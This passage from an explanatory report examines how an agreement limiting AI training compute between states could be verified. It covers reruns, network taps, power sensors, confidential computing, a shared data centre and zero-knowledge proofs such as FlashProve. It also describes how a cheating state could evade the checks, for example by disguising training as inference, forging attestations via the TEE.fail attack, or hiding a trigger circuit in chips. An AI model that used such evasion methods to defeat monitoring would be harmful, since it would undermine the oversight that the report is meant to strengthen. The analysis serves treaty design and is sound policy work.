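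Karvonen and colleagues tried this on three open models with 8 to 30 billion weights, generating about a million tokens in each of nine configurations per model. Some configurations were honest but used different chips or software, while others contained a deliberate fault. One fault was crudely rounding each weight to four bits, which makes a model cheaper to run. More than 98 per cent of tokens matched exactly between operator and Verifier. Within 300 tokens, the method distinguished the crude rounding from honest runs with an AUC above 0.999, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. A subtler change to how the two smaller models stored their working data typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect. All these scores allow for at most 1 per cent false alarms.

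The operator does no extra computation. The Verifier can often check an answer three to five times faster than the model generated it, because it already has the finished answer and can process all of it at once.

A variant compares compressed samples of the model's internal values and needs only two tokens to detect the crude rounding. In the hardest case, however, the operator had to send about seven extra bytes per token. The variant also cannot show that the model generated the text, because an operator could write any text and then compute the model's internal values for it.

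DiFR worked less well when the Verifier's hardware differed from the operator's. On the largest model, the standard version could no longer reliably detect a slight change in the randomness setting or a rare fault in choosing tokens, although other ways of combining the gaps helped. The test compared two generations of Nvidia chip. An American Verifier who reran work from Huawei chips on Nvidia ones would probably see larger differences even when the operator was honest, and would have to run the check on the other side's chips to avoid them.

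Rerunning training is even harder because each step starts from the result of the previous one, so rounding differences can grow as the run goes on. This is another reason to check only short stretches.

### Recording what passes through the cables

To find a job that the state left off its list, the Verifier needs a record that the state did not write. A network tap makes one by copying or hashing the data passing through a cable. Engineers could put taps between the chips, because chips must exchange data to train a large model together, or at the edge of the building, because the results must leave it before anyone outside can use them.

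*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a gateway device at the edge of the data centre that hashes everything entering or leaving and sends only the hashes to the Verifier. The Verifier can later pick any hash and require the state to check the data behind it by rerunning the computation. If an undeclared model wrote an answer, a rerun on the declared model will not reproduce it.

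The Prover's worry is that the Verifier's device might send out secrets along with the hashes. To guard against this, the design uses an optical splitter, a piece of glass fibre that divides a light signal into two identical copies and has no electronics in which either side could hide anything. One copy of each message goes to the Verifier and the other to the Prover, which recomputes the hashes and checks that the message contains nothing else.

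A state could also smuggle information out in the timing of the data or in the technical labels that computers attach to it. The gateway evens out the timing and overwrites the labels with random numbers. If one side chose those numbers, it could hide a message in them, so the two sides choose them together. Each picks a number and sends the other a commitment, which fixes the number without revealing it. Then both reveal their numbers and combine them. If the Prover picked 7 and the Verifier 5, they could add them and use the last digit, 2. Neither can steer the result, because neither can change its number after seeing the other's.

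Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months. Their gateway would make it hard to get the results of a secret calculation out of the building, but only if guards ensured that there was no other cable or transmitter. It would not prevent the calculation itself. The state would also have to store all the data behind the hashes for as long as the agreement required, and a busy link of 100 gigabits a second carries more than a petabyte (a million gigabytes) a day.

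Taps between the chips would give more direct evidence of training, but they would have to handle many more links, and faster ones. Amodo tested whether ordinary equipment could hash the traffic on a link carrying 400 gigabits a second. With the faster hashing methods, a 32-core server kept up with packets of 1,500 bytes or more but fell behind with the smallest packets. The built-in accelerator of a specialised Nvidia network processor reached only about 162 gigabits a second. Links of 1,600 gigabits a second are already coming into use.

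The hashes also have to be long enough that two different packets are unlikely to produce the same one. A 400-gigabit-per-second link can carry up to 595 million small packets a second. With 64-bit hashes, such a match would happen by chance after about nine seconds on average. With 128-bit hashes, it would take more than a thousand years.

The fastest methods in Amodo's tests rely on a secret key. This is a problem for the gateway because the Prover needs the key to recompute the hashes and check for stolen secrets, but might also be able to use it to forge them. BLAKE3, the method that works without a key, kept up only with the largest packets, of 9,000 bytes, though AI data centres use packets of that size heavily.

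A server on every link would also take up a lot of space. In *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, Cankaya points to small reprogrammable chips that automated stock traders already use in their networks and that can process at least 800 gigabits a second. Amodo plans to test that kind of chip next.

### Adding up the chips' time

Compute accounting means comparing the confirmed work with the chips' capacity. In the running example, the 100,000 chips can do about 1.26 × 10²⁷ FLOP a year. A run at the limit of 10²⁶ FLOP would use about 8 per cent of that, so a Verifier who loses track of 8 per cent of the chips' time over a year cannot rule out a forbidden run.

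The calculation is simple for a single job. As a rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per weight per token of training data. Suppose the state declares that it trained a model with 500 billion weights on 20 trillion tokens. That takes 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or 17.4 days on all the chips. If the job occupied them for 20 days, 2.6 days are unexplained, and the chips could have done another 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP in that time. Breakdowns and restarts, which are common in large runs, may account for the gap. But the unexplained time from 11 such jobs, which would fit into a year, would be enough for a run at the limit.

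The calculation depends on the chips' efficiency, which the example assumes is 40 per cent of their rated speed. If the state secretly reaches 50 per cent, each job takes only four-fifths of the time that the Verifier expects, and the state can use the remaining time for other work. Over a year, that time would allow about 3.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, enough for three forbidden runs, and every declared job could still pass its rerun. The Verifier could guard against this by assuming 50 per cent from the start, but then an honest operator at 40 per cent would seem to have a fifth of its capacity missing. Baker and colleagues list estimating the best achievable efficiency for a given job as an open problem.

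Chips also repeat some calculations for good reasons, for instance when storing the first result would take too much memory. A state could exaggerate the number of repeats to explain chip time that would otherwise look suspicious, so the Verifier has to check that the declared program needed the repeats.

*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* argues that even accurate totals would not be enough, because they show how much training took place but not whether an approved model was used for a forbidden purpose. It therefore proposes that the taps collect enough evidence to identify every pass through a model. The same record could be used to check many different rules, but this would require much more of the equipment than checking a limit on training FLOP.

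### Checking that an idle chip is idle

Operators will say that chips are idle during some of the unexplained time. The Verifier can test this by filling a chip's memory. It sends 80 gigabytes of random data, as much as the main memory of an H100 can hold, and then asks for a hash of that data combined with a fresh random number. Random data cannot be compressed, so a chip that answers promptly has no room left for a model. Sending the data would take less than two seconds over a link of 400 gigabits a second.

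Engineers developed such checks for much simpler devices. *Secure Memory Erasure in the Presence of Man-in-the-Middle Attackers* (2019) distinguishes them from memory attestation, in which the verifier reads the contents of the memory. A state would find attestation much harder to accept, because the memory might contain its model. The paper also notes that researchers commonly assume the device gets no outside help during the check. That assumption is doubtful in a data centre, where a neighbouring machine could store the random data and supply the answer.

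The Verifier would therefore have to isolate the chip or watch its cables during the check, and fill any other storage the chip could reach. Filling 30 terabytes of disks in a server would take about ten minutes over the same link. An operator could also reload a model right after the check. For these reasons, *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* treats memory wipes as an addition to taps rather than a replacement. Amodo is working on both.

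### Telling training from inference

An agreement might restrict training but not inference, so a Verifier may need to know which of the two a chip is doing. In inference, data passes forward through the model. A training step also sends the errors backward through the model and then updates the weights. During the update, the chip spends most of its time moving numbers in and out of memory, so its power use dips briefly in a recognisable way.

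In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a sensor around the power cable of one Nvidia H200 chip and made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 other kinds of work. A classifier sorted the recordings into training, inference and non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy on models it had not seen before. A Verifier would want a separate sensor because the operator's software reads the chip's own meters and could replay old values.

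They also tried four ways of disguising training as inference, each of which slowed the training by 28 to 69 per cent. They trained the classifier on three disguises at a time and tested it on the fourth. It detected at least 99 per cent of the training under three of the disguises, but only 48 to 88 per cent under the other. Adding a rule that checked for the power dip raised this to at least 98 per cent.

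A classifier of this kind may miss a disguise that nobody thought of. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) therefore built a monitor from recordings of permitted work only and had it flag anything that looked different. Using 23.4 hours of recordings from one H200 with a small model, the monitor flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the five-second windows that contained training, including training under five disguises. It also detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

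The weak point of this method is the recording of permitted work. When Kimpson left idle time out of the recording, the monitor raised alarms almost constantly while the chip was idle, so inspectors would notice the mistake. But if the operator manages to run some training while the inspectors are recording, the monitor can learn to accept training and raise no alarm. Inspectors can test the monitor by running their own training job, but this did not expose every such failure.

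One false alarm in 8.8 hours is a good result for one chip. At the same rate, sensors on all 100,000 chips would send the Verifier more than 11,000 false alarms an hour. It would therefore have to look for patterns, such as hundreds of chips raising the alarm together, which a large training run would probably cause. Nobody has yet shown how well this works across a whole data centre.

In 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought that identifying a chip's work from its power use would probably be difficult against a determined state, though perhaps feasible if inspectors had temporary access to the code. The two experiments from 2026 had better results than that suggests, but each used only one chip, and Kimpson did not test an operator who studies the detector and adapts to it, as a state with a large secret programme surely would.

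#### Limiting the traffic instead

Scher and Thiergart preferred to make large training runs impractical. Operators would divide their chips into groups of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each group and slow ones to the outside. Inference would still work because prompts and answers are small, but training across groups would be slow because the chips have to exchange updates to the model's weights.

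Suppose each group may send 100 megabytes a second. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a chat service sends about 200 bytes of packaging with each token, so the group could still deliver up to 500,000 tokens a second. If it took part in training a model with 100 billion weights, each update would be about 200 gigabytes and take 33 minutes to send. A run with 100,000 updates would last more than six years.

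However, newer training methods let groups of chips work separately for long periods between exchanges of updates. With only one exchange every 500 steps, the transfers in this example would take less than five days in total. A cap tight enough to prevent this might also block legitimate services, especially those that receive video. Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification* proposes adding a router that sends each inference request to a random group, which makes it harder to use the requests to coordinate training. The method needs no reruns or traffic analysis, so it exposes few secrets.

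#### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning makes training hard to distinguish from inference, because the model's repeated attempts at a task are themselves inference. Suppose 90,000 chips run the attempts and 10,000 adjust the weights. Power sensors on the 90,000 would correctly detect inference, even though those chips are helping to train a model.

A traffic cap would not stop the attempts from leaving the group either, since they are mostly text. It would slow the return of the improved weights more. In the earlier example, each new copy would take 33 minutes to arrive, but a developer might accept making attempts with a slightly outdated model.

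Taps at the edge of the building are more useful here because they would record the attempts going out and the large files of weights coming in, and the Verifier could ask the state to explain both. The text of sampled requests might also reveal the work, since ordinary customers rarely submit the same mathematics problem a thousand times. Developers sometimes do this when testing a finished model, so the repetition would justify asking questions but would not prove a violation.

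How the Verifier uses the evidence then depends on the wording of the limit. If a run uses 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to adjust the weights and 9 × 10²⁵ to make the attempts, it stays well below a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP that counts only the adjustments. The run exceeds the limit if both count, but the Verifier then has to trace which inference outputs went into training.

### Adding devices or building checks into chips

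Chip makers could build some of these checks into the chips, as Shavit proposed for saving copies of weights. Baker and colleagues think built-in features could eventually give the most precise results, because they can most closely monitor what a chip is doing. They would take longer to introduce, since new chips take years to design and produce. Shavit noted in 2023 that manufacturers had already sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips, many of them without the security features that his plan required. Each side would also have to believe that the manufacturer had not hidden anything in the design.

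Devices added to existing chips could be ready sooner. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* aims for devices that can be installed within weeks or months and cost less than 10 per cent as much as the hardware they monitor, ideally less than 1 per cent. For 100,000 chips at $30,000 each, 1 per cent is $30 million, or $300 per chip. A few gateways at the edge of the building might fit within that budget. A $10,000 hashing server for each chip would add a third to the price of the hardware.

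| Method | Speed of rollout | Precision | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features built into chips | Years, as older chips may need replacing | Potentially the highest | New chip designs and early replacement |
| Taps at the building's edge, with reruns | A demonstration device within months, a full system later | High for declared work, indirect for secret work inside | Data storage and trusted machines |
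| Taps between chips, with reruns | Slower, with open technical questions | Higher for training | Fast devices on a very large number of links |
| Power sensors | Can go on existing chips, but tests so far used one chip | Good for training against inference, poor for which model ran | A sensor for each monitored chip, and work on false alarms |
| Traffic caps | Minor changes to existing technology | Limits the work without identifying it | A reorganised network and less flexible services |
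| Memory wipes | Still at the testing stage | Shows only that memory was free at that moment | Interruptions to service |

Some designs fall between the two. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) covers both built-in and retrofitted versions of a secure processor that sits with the AI chip inside a protective enclosure. One of its examples is counting the FLOP a job uses across many chips. Scher and Thiergart estimated that engineers could probably design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips.

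Baker and colleagues expect that a state could get around both the built-in and the added devices until researchers make substantial progress on the open problems. An early agreement would therefore depend more on inspectors and guards than a later one would. States could start by adding gateways and power sensors to the chips they already have, and require built-in features in new ones. Most of the older chips would wear out within a few years, so no one would have to replace them early.

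## Proving compliance without giving away secrets

To let a Verifier rerun a sampled job, a state has to load its model, data and code into machines that its rival helped to build. Taps and power sensors also put the rival's equipment close to these secrets. A government that intends to comply might still refuse to be checked because it fears exposing them.

The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman see this transparency-security tradeoff as the main reason arms control is so rare. According to War on the Rocks' summary of their argument, states need enough transparency to judge whether an adversary is complying, but the same access can reveal the inspected state's weaknesses, which its adversary could exploit in a later crisis or war. The tradeoff is worst where permitted and forbidden work happen side by side, as they could in a data centre.

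One of Coe and Vaynman's cases is Iraq in the 1990s. The security services that protected Saddam Hussein also helped hide his weapons programmes, so United Nations inspectors who investigated the concealment also learned about his protection. In 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the inspections to eavesdrop on Iraqi communications. By then, American and British aircraft had bombed some of the security services' buildings.

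The tradeoff can block an agreement that both sides want. In the earlier example, mutual restraint was worth 3 to each state and an open race 1, so a state will give up secrets worth at most 2 to get the agreement. The checks also have to catch more than half of all violations. Suppose full access would catch 80 per cent but expose secrets worth 2.5, while a short tour would catch 20 per cent and expose secrets worth 0.5. Neither would make the agreement possible, but a test that caught 60 per cent and exposed secrets worth 1 would.

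### What each side needs to hide

Besides its models' weights, the Prover will want to protect its training methods and data, which may be just as valuable. Its chips may also hold customers' private messages or be used to analyse intelligence. War on the Rocks lists further secrets about the industry as a whole, such as how quickly the state could mobilise its chips, where its bottlenecks are, and which data centres support national-security work. An enemy could use these facts to choose targets.

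The Verifier also has secrets to protect. If it wants to test whether a model could help someone make a pathogen, a Prover that saw the questions in advance could train the model to fail them. The questions might also be dangerous in themselves, or reveal how much the Verifier's own laboratories know. A request to visit a particular building can reveal that the Verifier has an informant there, unless the Verifier mixes such requests with random ones.

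The test therefore has to run on data hidden from the Verifier, using questions hidden from the Prover. Harack and colleagues list transparent infrastructure with secret test content among their best practices. Both sides can then examine the machines and the program that runs the test, while the Verifier keeps the questions secret.

### Checking a warhead without seeing it

New START gave its inspectors no way to confirm that a warhead was genuine without revealing its design. Physicists have worked on this problem for decades. Their first solution was the information barrier, a sealed box containing a radiation detector and a simple computer. The computer checks the measurements against agreed criteria, such as whether the plutonium is weapons-grade and whether there is enough of it, and switches on a green or a red light. The United States, Russia and the IAEA developed such equipment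 from 1996 to 2002.

The host worries that the box secretly stores the measurements, and the inspector worries that the host can make the green light come on. In 2014 Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a check that doesn't use a computer.

In their method, a machine fires neutrons through a warhead at an array of detectors, small tubes of gel in which passing neutrons leave bubbles. Dense parts of the warhead stop more neutrons, so the bubble counts would normally form a picture of the design. To prevent this, the host secretly preloads each tube with bubbles. Suppose a genuine warhead would add 200 bubbles to one tube and 700 to another. The host preloads them with 800 and 300, and after the test both contain about 1,000. The inspector, who expects about 1,000 everywhere, learns only that the object matches the preloads.

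If the host presents a fake without a dense core, and 600 neutrons reach the first tube instead of 200, the total is 1,400 instead of 1,000. Random variation in a count of 1,000 is typically about 32, so the inspector can be sure that something is wrong.

If the host preloaded exactly 800 bubbles, the variation in the total could leak information, because a count averaging 700 fluctuates more than one averaging 200. The host therefore draws each preload at random from a Poisson distribution, which neutron counts also follow. Two independent Poisson counts averaging 800 and 200 add up to a Poisson count averaging 1,000. Averages of 300 and 700 give the same distribution, so the fluctuations reveal nothing about the warhead.

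A cheating host could adjust the preloads to suit the fake. To prevent this, the host prepares two sets of tubes, and the inspector chooses which set to use on the suspect object. The other set is used on a warhead that both sides accept as genuine, perhaps one that the inspector picked at random from a deployed missile. If the host prepares one set to suit the fake and the other to suit the real warhead, there is a one-in-two chance that the inspector assigns each set to the object it suits. Over ten rounds, the host's chance of passing off the fake falls to 1 in 1,024.

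Researchers tested the method in 2016 on blocks of steel and aluminium, but no treaty has used it. It has two weaknesses that matter for AI as well. The comparison is useless if the warhead that both sides accept as genuine is a fake. The method also protects the design only when the test succeeds. If the host's crew accidentally mounts a real warhead crooked, the counts differ from 1,000 in a pattern that depends on the warhead's shape.

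### Running the test inside a protected chip

Confidential computing is the closest AI counterpart to the sealed box. Suppose a government has secret test questions and a company has a secret model. They could run the test as follows:

1. They agree on a program that puts the questions to the model and outputs only a score, and both read its code.
2. The operator loads the program into an enclave, a protected part of a processor. The hardware encrypts the enclave's memory so that even the owner of the computer cannot read it.
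3. The chip hashes the program and signs the hash, together with a fresh random number from each side, using a secret key that the manufacturer installed. This signed message is called an attestation.
4. Each side checks the signature and compares the hash with that of the program it read. The random numbers show that nobody is replaying an old attestation.
5. If everything matches, each side sends the enclave a key to its encrypted data.
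6. The enclave decrypts the model and the questions, runs the test and releases the score.

OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, tested an arrangement of this kind with the UK's AI Security Institute and Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models. The pilot showed that the procedure could work, but it used a small public model and public biology questions as stand-ins, so no attacker had a reason to try to break the procedure.

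Companies also want the technology for their own use. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* presents it as a way to secure the company's model weights and its users' data. States could benefit from companies' investment in the technology, but under an AI agreement, the party suspected of cheating may own the building that houses the servers, which would let it open them and tamper with them for months.

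In 2025 academic researchers published an attack called TEE.fail, which used cheap equipment placed between a server's processor and its memory to extract the keys that sign attestations. Anyone with such a key could make an ordinary computer pass as an enclave. The Verifier would then send its secret questions to that computer and get back whatever score the Prover chose.

Song (2026) also objects in *FlashProve-Next* that attestation moves trust to the chip maker's keys, firmware and defences against leaks, and ties the procedure to particular chips. The procedure would not cover Google's or Amazon's own AI chips, for example. Two states that use different manufacturers would have to accept each other's manufacturers or find another way to run the test.

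### A data centre that both sides guard

Two states could put the whole computer in a building that neither controls alone, instead of relying on protection inside a chip. Harack and colleagues propose a mutually verified data centre of this kind, and single-purpose devices that record commitments in the ordinary data centres where the work takes place.

The Verifier might begin a check by choosing one of the commitments, such as the one covering ten seconds of a training run in March. The Prover's couriers bring the encrypted data to the building, where guards from both sides admit them. The machines rerun the ten seconds or search the training data for forbidden material. Both sides inspect the result before it leaves the building. Then they wipe the machines or shred the disks in front of each other.

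The building needs shielding to block radio signals and should have as few cables as possible. Each side also has to be confident that the other has not tampered with the machines. The two sides could buy more chips than they need and each take apart a random sample. The dismantled chips can't go back into service, but the building needs few chips overall. At $30,000 each, 1,000 chips would cost $30 million.

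Limiting the size of the results protects large secrets very well. A score between 0 and 1,000 contains at most about 10 bits of information. A model with 500 billion weights, each stored in 8 bits, contains 4 trillion bits. Even if the Verifier received 1,000 scores a year and every bit revealed part of the weights, copying them all would take about 400 million years.

Small secrets are harder to protect. A single answer could reveal whether a model learned from intercepted Chinese radio traffic, and a dishonest Verifier could slip a question about it into a biology test. The Prover cannot read all the questions without spoiling the test, but it could ask to see a random 100 out of 1,000 afterwards. The Verifier would then stop using those 100. If 5 per cent of the questions were improper, the Prover would have a better than 99 per cent chance of finding at least one. If only one question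 were improper, the chance of finding it would be just 10 per cent. But if the program released only the total score, the Verifier would find it almost impossible to work out the model's answer to that question.

The Prover also takes a physical risk by sending its secrets to the building. If relations collapsed during a check, the host country's police could seize the machines. States could reduce this risk by bringing in only small samples, wiping them the same day, and keeping the decryption keys in a device that erases them if anyone opens it. Sampling does not help when a test needs the entire model.

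An inspector would have to rely on the guards every day the building operated. The building's great advantage is flexibility, since it can run any test that both sides can program.

### Mathematical proofs instead of shared machines

A state could avoid sending its secrets anywhere by using a zero-knowledge proof, a piece of data that lets the recipient check that a calculation was correct without seeing the private numbers in it. The Prover creates the proof and the Verifier checks it, each on its own computers.

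Such proofs are possible because checking a calculation can be much easier than doing it. Language models spend most of their time multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers. Suppose the Prover claims that

A × B = C, where A = [1 2; 3 4], B = [5 6; 7 8] and C = [19 22; 43 50].

Semicolons separate the rows. The Verifier picks two random numbers, say 1 and 10, and multiplies B by them to get 65 and 87. Multiplying A by these results gives 239 and 543. Multiplying C by 1 and 10 also gives 239 and 543, so the claim passes. If the Prover had changed the 22 in C to 23, multiplying C would have given 249 instead of 239. A false answer can pass only if the random numbers happen to cancel the error, which is very unlikely when they come from a large range.

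For matrices with 10,000 rows and columns, the usual method takes a trillion multiplications, while this check takes 300 million. In a zero-knowledge proof, the Prover commits to the secret matrices, then lets the Verifier run similar checks on versions disguised with random numbers. The Prover can avoid exchanging messages for every check by hashing its commitments to generate the Verifier's random numbers. It cannot choose convenient numbers, because any change to the commitments changes them.

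#### What FlashProve can do

A model's provider first publishes a commitment to the model's weights, and can then attach a proof to each reply showing that it came from those weights. *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (Anthropic, 2026) suggests that such proofs could help verify compliance with requirements on the pace of AI development. Anthropic published FlashProve, an open-source prototype for these proofs, on 2 November 2026.

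Anthropic tested the system on Llama 4 Maverick, a model from Meta with 400 billion weights, of which about 17 billion are active for each token. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), a proof for a request of 1,024 tokens is about 19 megabytes. Checking it takes 17 seconds on a processor running 24 threads, or 21 seconds on a single thread. Preparing the commitment takes the provider about 39 minutes, and it then covers about 16 million requests.

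According to the press reports, making the proofs takes roughly 70 to 95 times the GPU time that vLLM, a widely used program for running models, needs to process the same text as a prompt. Song, citing Anthropic's technical report, gives a range of 71 to 93. The ratio would be lower for a service that mostly writes long answers, because models write replies more slowly than they read prompts.

Even so, this is a large improvement. Anthropic says an earlier system, VerInf, took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens from the same model, according to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026). At the speeds given in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026), FlashProve would need about a minute for one request of that length, or an average of nine seconds per request when it handles 24 together. *Sable* (2026) describes a competing system that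 does not yet hide the weights. It includes a comparison in which FlashProve takes about a fiftieth as long per active weight and token as zkLLM, an earlier system running on an older chip.

#### What a FlashProve proof covers

The proof establishes that, at the token positions it checks, the reply agrees with a version of the committed model that uses only whole-number arithmetic and always picks the highest-scoring token. Commercial services usually use decimal fractions and some randomness. Ticong's *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* describes a test in which none of 192 replies generated with ordinary arithmetic matched the whole-number model's top choice at every position. An operator could therefore serve the right model and still be unable to prove it. FlashProve's looser setting accepts some deviations, but passing it does not establish how the operator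 produced the text.

Ticong points out that the main speed test checked only one token per request, although Anthropic found no measurable difference when it checked every token of the reply. The current version also handles at most 1,024 tokens of context and works only with models that, like Maverick, use part of their network for each token. A Verifier must get the model's commitment from a source it trusts. Otherwise a state could have one model tested and prove that a different one was answering requests. Running the safety tests in the shared data centre, on weights that match the same commitment, would prevent this.

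The proof hides the weights but not the model's architecture. According to Infobae, Anthropic warns that the time taken to make a proof might also leak information about the weights, which this version does not prevent. The mathematical guarantee also depends on the software. Anthropic used Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, to prove that the method is sound and to write a slow checking program. Help Net Security reports that the company does not promise that its paper, the Lean version and the fast checking program people would use all match. The slow and fast programs agreed on every proof in Anthropic's tests.

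Song identifies another leak, which occurs when a proof fails because ordinary and whole-number arithmetic disagree. Each failure reveals a little about numbers hidden inside the model, and after enough requests an observer could use the failures to tell one hidden model from another. A warhead placed crookedly during an inspection poses the same problem, because the test can fail even though nobody cheated, and the failure reveals part of the secret.

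Song's own system, FlashProve-Next, proves that ordinary arithmetic stayed within a permitted rounding error, and checks only a random sample of the calculation. At its default setting, a cheater could replace just under half of the tokens in every reply and always pass. Reducing that share to a tenth would make proofs take about 6.6 times as much computation. In one test, a proof for a model with only 0.6 billion weights took 450 seconds of GPU time. The paper is a preprint by a single author, and the full argument that the system's fastest version hides everything is unfinished.

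#### Using proofs in an agreement

By Anthropic's ratio, proving a reply takes 70 to 95 times as much computation as running the model. A state therefore cannot prove every reply, but it could commit to all of them and prove a random sample. Proving one in 1,000 would add about 7 to 9.5 per cent to the computation. If a data centre answered a million requests a day and secretly used a forbidden model for 1 per cent of them, its chance of avoiding discovery that day, with 1,000 random proofs, would be about 1 in 23,000.

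The proofs would cover only the replies that the state reported. If its chips also trained a secret model, every proof could still be valid, so the Verifier would need the compute accounting described earlier. Proofs of inference therefore suit an agreement that halts training and lets approved models keep running. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification*, warns against putting most technical and political effort into that approach. She writes that verifying training is probably harder but would let states allow some training within agreed limits.

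Zero-knowledge proofs could in principle cover training as well. *AViD Workshop 2026*, a report on a research meeting, says groups at the University of Birmingham and the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab discussed using them to prove how much computation was used to train a model. No one has done this for a large training run, which takes far more computation than producing a single reply.

| | Confidential computing | Neutral data centre | Zero-knowledge proof |
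|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Low, since many recent chips have the feature | A guarded building, trusted machines, and transport for each sample | About 70 to 95 times prompt processing for each proof |
| Maturity | In commercial use | A design that nobody has built | A research prototype for short requests |
| What leaks in normal use | The result, and possibly timing and power patterns | The result, and the size and timing of deliveries | The result and the architecture, and possibly timing |
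| Resistance to a capable state | Weak if the state has the machine | Potentially strong, if guards and hardware checks hold | Strong against tampering with hardware, but dependent on correct software |
| Best use | Company audits, or extra protection inside a guarded building | Tests on secret training data and models | Showing that a known model gave a particular answer |

The neutral data centre looks like the most useful of these options for a first agreement between the United States and China, even though it does not exist yet. Confidential computing gives too much advantage to a state that holds the machines, and current zero-knowledge proofs cannot check training data or a large training run.

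### What a rival could infer from a year of reports

War on the Rocks argues that even narrow compliance data could reveal far more than compliance. A series of totals might show how often a laboratory runs experiments, and a record of which chips are out of service might show how reliable a country's computing base is. A rival could combine this data with satellite images, power use, job advertisements and scientific papers. It could also store the data and study it years later with better AI.

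Suppose a state reports its total training computation every week. The figure is 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP for several months, rises to 9 × 10²⁴ for eight weeks in spring, and falls again. The state has stayed within the limit of 10²⁶ FLOP per model, but its rival can guess that the state trained a major model in those eight weeks and will probably release it in summer.

The state could reveal less by reporting only once a quarter, and only whether it stayed within the limit. But a forbidden run on all the chips in the running example takes 29 days, so a quarterly report could arrive two months after the run had finished. A machine in the shared data centre could instead check the figures weekly, send an alarm immediately if it found a breach, and otherwise report once a quarter. It would also have to send a regular signal that it was working. Otherwise the Prover could disconnect it, and the rival would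 take the silence for compliance.

Combining figures from many sites also hides detail, unless the Verifier can compare totals for overlapping groups. If one report gives the total for 40 data centres and another gives the total for 39 of them, the Verifier can subtract to find the figure for the omitted one. The agreement should fix the groups in advance and prevent the Verifier from choosing new ones. The chip register is harder to combine this way because inspectors need exact locations and serial numbers to find missing chips. States could keep the repair log in the shared building and let inspectors see only the entries for the racks they have chosen to visit.

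Limiting how long the Verifier may keep data would address the danger of later analysis, but only for data that never leaves the shared building. Once a government has a copy, nobody can prove that it has deleted all its copies. Even encrypted copies are risky, because a future computer might break the encryption. Razzaq notes that FlashProve relies on hash functions, which Anthropic says would protect it against quantum computers, but not every method of hiding data has this protection.

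War on the Rocks calls for monitoring systems with "filterability", meaning that the evidence of compliance can be separated from everything else and the inspected state can verify what the system collected, kept and disclosed. The article considers it conjecture whether this could work for AI computing against another state. A device like the gateway designed by Cankaya and colleagues would meet part of the filterability requirement. It gives the Prover a copy of every message to the Verifier, so the Prover could see exactly what its rival had received, but not what the rival could infer from it.

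The objection is therefore much stronger against weekly totals and repair logs than against a quarterly yes-or-no answer, which adds little to what a rival can already see by satellite. Before signing, each government could test how much its reports would reveal. It would give its intelligence analysts a year of realistic reports, along with whatever a rival could gather elsewhere, and ask them to reconstruct the country's AI programme.

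## Who and what must still be trusted

A quarterly yes-or-no answer reveals little about the state that gives it, but the government that receives it still has to take much on trust. Suppose a machine in a shared data centre reports that China made no undeclared training run above 10²⁶ FLOP last quarter. An official in Washington can accept this without believing the Chinese president, but she has to believe that the machine ran the agreed program, that the taps and sensors recorded what the chips did, that guards kept intruders out, and that somebody would have noticed a hidden site.

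In engineering, a root of trust is the part of a system that every other check relies on. A camera can watch a door and an inspector can examine the seal on the camera, but the Verifier eventually has to accept something without a further check. The designers can decide what the Verifier accepts this way, and whether everything depends on one root of trust or several.

For this one claim, the Verifier depends on at least eight groups of people.

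| Group | What could go wrong | Remedy | What the remedy leaves over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip designers | A hidden function in every chip they design | Rerunning jobs on another maker's chips | Less exact comparisons, and faults common to both makers |
| Chip factories | Altered circuits in some chips, or unreported output | Joint inspection, and random selection of chips | A few altered chips among many |
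| Makers of taps and sensors | Devices that skip data or spy | Joint manufacture, and dismantling of a random sample | Tampering after installation |
| Authors of the checking code | A bug, deliberate or not | Open code, and two-party approval of changes | Bugs that both sides miss, and deadlock over repairs |
| Guards | Bribery or carelessness | Pairs with one guard from each side | Seizure of the building by the host country |
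| Inspectors | Missed clues, bribery or spying | Mixed teams, escorts and random choice of sites | Sites that nobody thinks of visiting |
| Evaluators in AI companies | Dependence on the company | Independent funding and a right to publish | Redactions, and work that the company hides from them |
| Analysts | Misread evidence or political pressure | Separate teams working from the same data | Shared assumptions and secret sources |

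### Why nobody can fully inspect a finished chip

A hidden circuit in the trusted machines could make every check they perform unreliable. It might do nothing until a particular 128-bit number appeared in the data, then report a match regardless of the calculation's result. A cheating state would put that number in the records of its forbidden jobs. Ordinary testing would almost certainly miss the circuit, because there are about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible numbers, and trying them all at a billion per second would take more than 10²² years.

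Finding the circuit by inspecting the chip is also very hard. An H100 has 80 billion transistors on a piece of silicon less than three centimetres across, with more than a dozen layers of wiring on top. The narrowest wires are a few tens of nanometres (millionths of a millimetre) apart, too close together to distinguish with visible light. An electron microscope can distinguish them, but only near the surface, so a technician has to polish away each layer to see the next, which destroys the chip. X-rays from large research accelerators can resolve details of this size, but researchers have had to cut out a speck of the chip or grind it thin first.

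Imaging the chip is also slow. At 5 nanometres per pixel, an image of one layer of an H100 has about 33 trillion pixels. A microscope that recorded 100 million pixels a second would take nearly four days per layer, or about eight weeks for 15 layers.

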